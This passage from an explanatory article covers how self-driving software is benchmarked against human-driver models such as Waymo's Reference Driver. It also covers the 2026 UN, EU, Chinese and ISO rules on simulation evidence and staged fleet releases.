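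Waymo's NIEON model, the attentive driver described earlier, was more flexible about reaction times. Waymo (2022) explained that reaction time starts when the situation departs from what the driver expected, and that drivers respond faster to a sudden event than to a gradual one. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used the model as the benchmark in 16 reconstructed conflicts. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the human model prevented 10. Even if the software prevented every crash that the model did, their results would differ in only two cases, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.5. The stronger result is that the software's risk of serious injury was lower than or equal to the model's in every case. There must be some ties, because both prevented at least six of the same crashes.

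### How the Reference Driver works

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more complete model of a human driver, in the journal *Nature Communications*. Waymo (2026) calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the method. At each time step, the model does the following:

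1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing, which is called *looming*. For a vehicle of width $W$ at distance $d$ with closing speed $\Delta v$, the looming rate is roughly $W\Delta v/d^2$. At twice the distance it is a quarter as large, and the model can't detect it below a certain threshold.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. Paths that obey traffic rules get more weight, until the other vehicle starts to break those rules.
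3. It works out how badly its current plan would turn out across those paths. The plan scores worse if it leads to a collision, a small safety margin, harsh braking or steering, a departure from the lane, or a speed far from the one the driver wanted. This score is the model's *surprise*.
4. It adds up the surprise over time. In simplified form, if $S_t$ is the surprise at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, the total is $E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda S_t$.
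5. When $E_t$ reaches a threshold, the model searches for a new plan. It considers only a limited number, because people under time pressure can't consider every option. Below the threshold, it just extends the old plan.

For example, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise. Moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so the total response time is 1.4 seconds. This time depends on the situation rather than a fixed setting. In a more urgent case, at 25 m/s with a one-second gap, the model detects the braking in about 0.2 seconds, then brakes and steers around the car.

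The researchers compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Pooled results of earlier studies | Response times and braking force varied with urgency much as in people |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 responses for each of three paths, from a driving simulator in Leeds | Similar pattern of collisions; steering typically at least 0.5 s late for the shallowest path |
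| Car turns into the lane without giving way | 26 responses for each of two variants, from a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada | Median reaction times generally within 0.2 s |

The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two conflicts and left them unchanged for the third, Guelph, so the Guelph result is the best evidence that the model can predict behaviour in a new situation. They also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted much too fast and avoided crashes that people had in the more urgent Guelph variant. No reduced version matched people's behaviour across all three conflicts as well as the full model did.

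### What passing the Reference Driver would show

A good model of human driving also reproduces human failures. In the Leeds study, most people crashed when the oncoming car headed straight at them, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. A self-driving car that crashed in 75% of runs would do better than the model, yet some of these crashes were physically avoidable. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%. When they removed its uncertainty about the other car's path, it avoided every crash, mostly by steering left early. The researchers caution that this was the right choice only in hindsight, since an early swerve could cause a collision if the oncoming car returned to its own lane. Still, a regulator could reasonably expect more from a machine that can measure the other car's path more precisely and compare more plans than a person.

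Passing would show that the software handles these conflicts at least as well as an attentive person with ordinary human limits. It is less clear whether that person counts as careful, because Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to how study participants typically responded. *Better Than Whom?*, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, reports that the safety researcher Phil Koopman wants a comparison with a careful and competent driver who adapts to the context. Such a driver might slow down beside a school before any child appears. Waymo says that ReD can model this kind of anticipation, but the published comparisons with people cover only responses to another vehicle's dangerous move.

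Those comparisons also include only one other vehicle, which doesn't react, and no pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and potentially suitable for thousands of scenarios, but in the published version the researchers chose the relevant traffic rules separately for each scenario. A large test set would therefore need either a general set of rules or a lot of manual work.

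Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo, so independent use of the benchmark matters. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence that allows other researchers to check the model and publish benchmark results, but doesn't appear to allow a competing company to use the code for its own release decisions. Waymo says it is working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, to agree on how to use such models.

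### The UN rules

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 also use a human benchmark. According to UN News, automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But the rules don't set a single crash rate that a car must achieve in simulation. At a March 2026 session summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative said the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, monitoring and a *safety case*.

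Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians in daylight at least as well as a careful driver. Its evidence could be 2,000 simulated crossings, paired track tests that support the braking model, and road data on how often people step into traffic. An assessor can challenge each part of the argument, for example by asking whether the track tests included wet roads.

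A June amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible by documenting the scope of each simulation toolchain and identifying its limitations. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, and after release they must monitor their vehicles and report on their performance. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

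There are two legal instruments, with different routes into force:

- UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation takes effect six months after the notification of 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. That would be about 30 January 2027. (UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which can't be right for this regulation.)
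- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without a system of government approval before sale, such as the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law, so there is no single starting date.

### EU, Chinese and ISO requirements

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It allows virtual testing as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible, including how accurate it is and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain. The EU limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year.

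The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules from 24 March 2026, as a step towards lifting that limit for automated valet parking. A car that parks itself may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path, including those that cut in or cross, even if a human driver could not. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 0.55 metres from 10 km/h, not counting reaction time. A manufacturer whose cars pass between rows of parked vehicles may therefore have to set a much lower speed. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

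China's safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles* reports that the standard requires simulation, field and road tests for vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a driver ready to take over.

Even with these rules, an assessor can't easily judge an unfamiliar simulator, but a new ISO document should help. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that ISO had published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a common method for judging whether a simulator is fit for testing automated vehicles. The method assesses how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how the team uses it. Assessing use is sensible because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results on scenarios outside its validated range.

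ISO/PAS 34506 can support the evidence for approval under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish before it has full agreement on an international standard. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, who contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests that it may not yet deal fully with learned world models.

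Robots and recommender systems seem to have no equivalent. EU law requires machinery manufacturers to assess hazards and very large online platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems, but neither requirement includes a simulation test or a standard for simulator credibility. The ISO document's principles are meant to extend to ships and aircraft. A robotics team could also use the document's three levels, but would need to add its own tests for contact and friction.

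### How much should simulation count as proof?

Quirke considers simulation central to any credible safety case. The UN rules give it an important role, but El Comercio's *Autos sin conductor* reports that they treat any one of simulation, track tests and road tests as insufficient on its own. Another proposal would let virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the idea did not settle how to define levels of credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

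A team can set a safety margin by comparing paired real and simulated runs. If the real failure rate has been up to three times the simulated rate, a team that allows a 5% failure rate in reality should require less than 1.7% in simulation. The team also needs a reason to think the ratio will hold for the new version.

The evidence needed also depends on the decision. A simulated failure can justify delaying a release, since a false alarm mostly wastes time. Simulations without failures are enough to justify a small supervised trial if the validation supports it. They are a much weaker reason to put the software in every car at once, because a mistake in the simulator would then affect the whole fleet.

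### Release in stages

A staged release tests the simulator's predictions before many people depend on them. The team writes down what it expects to happen, releases the new version to a few vehicles and compares the results with what it wrote.

Rare injuries are no use for this comparison, because a small fleet will almost certainly have none. The team needs a more common event, such as hard braking after another car cuts in. Suppose it predicts 1,000 cut-ins over 100,000 km, with hard braking in 20% of them, or 200 events. Fifty cars driving 200 km a day cover that distance in ten days. They record 290 events, far more than chance would explain. The details show what to correct:

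| What the fleet recorded | Likely problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 cut-ins, hard braking in 20% | Wrong exposure | Update the scenario weights |
| 1,000 cut-ins, hard braking in 29% | Wrong behaviour in simulation | Compare individual events with simulated copies |

The old version should keep running on similar routes at the same time. If its hard-braking rate also rose by 45%, the cause is probably something like heavy rain, not the new software. The team then corrects the simulator, makes a new prediction and expands the trial only if the result is still acceptable. The team should also decide in advance which events would make it withdraw the new version, such as any collision with a pedestrian that a careful driver would have avoided.

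Later stages have enough mileage to compare crashes directly, and it helps to predict each type of crash separately. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other drivers ran into the back of them only 40% less often. A simulator that predicted the right total could still be wrong about both kinds of rear-end crash. The researchers read the crash descriptions themselves to decide which crashes people would have reported to the police, and they warn that this won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

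A recommender team might first release the model to 1% of users, chosen at random. The team can check the simulator's predictions about clicks within days, but predictions about boredom or users leaving may take months to check, so the team should keep a small group on the old version even after everyone else has switched. A robot team can start with plastic cups inside a guarded area and measure how often the real gripper slips. If the simulator predicted 2% and the real rate is 6%, the team should correct the friction model before the robot handles any glass.
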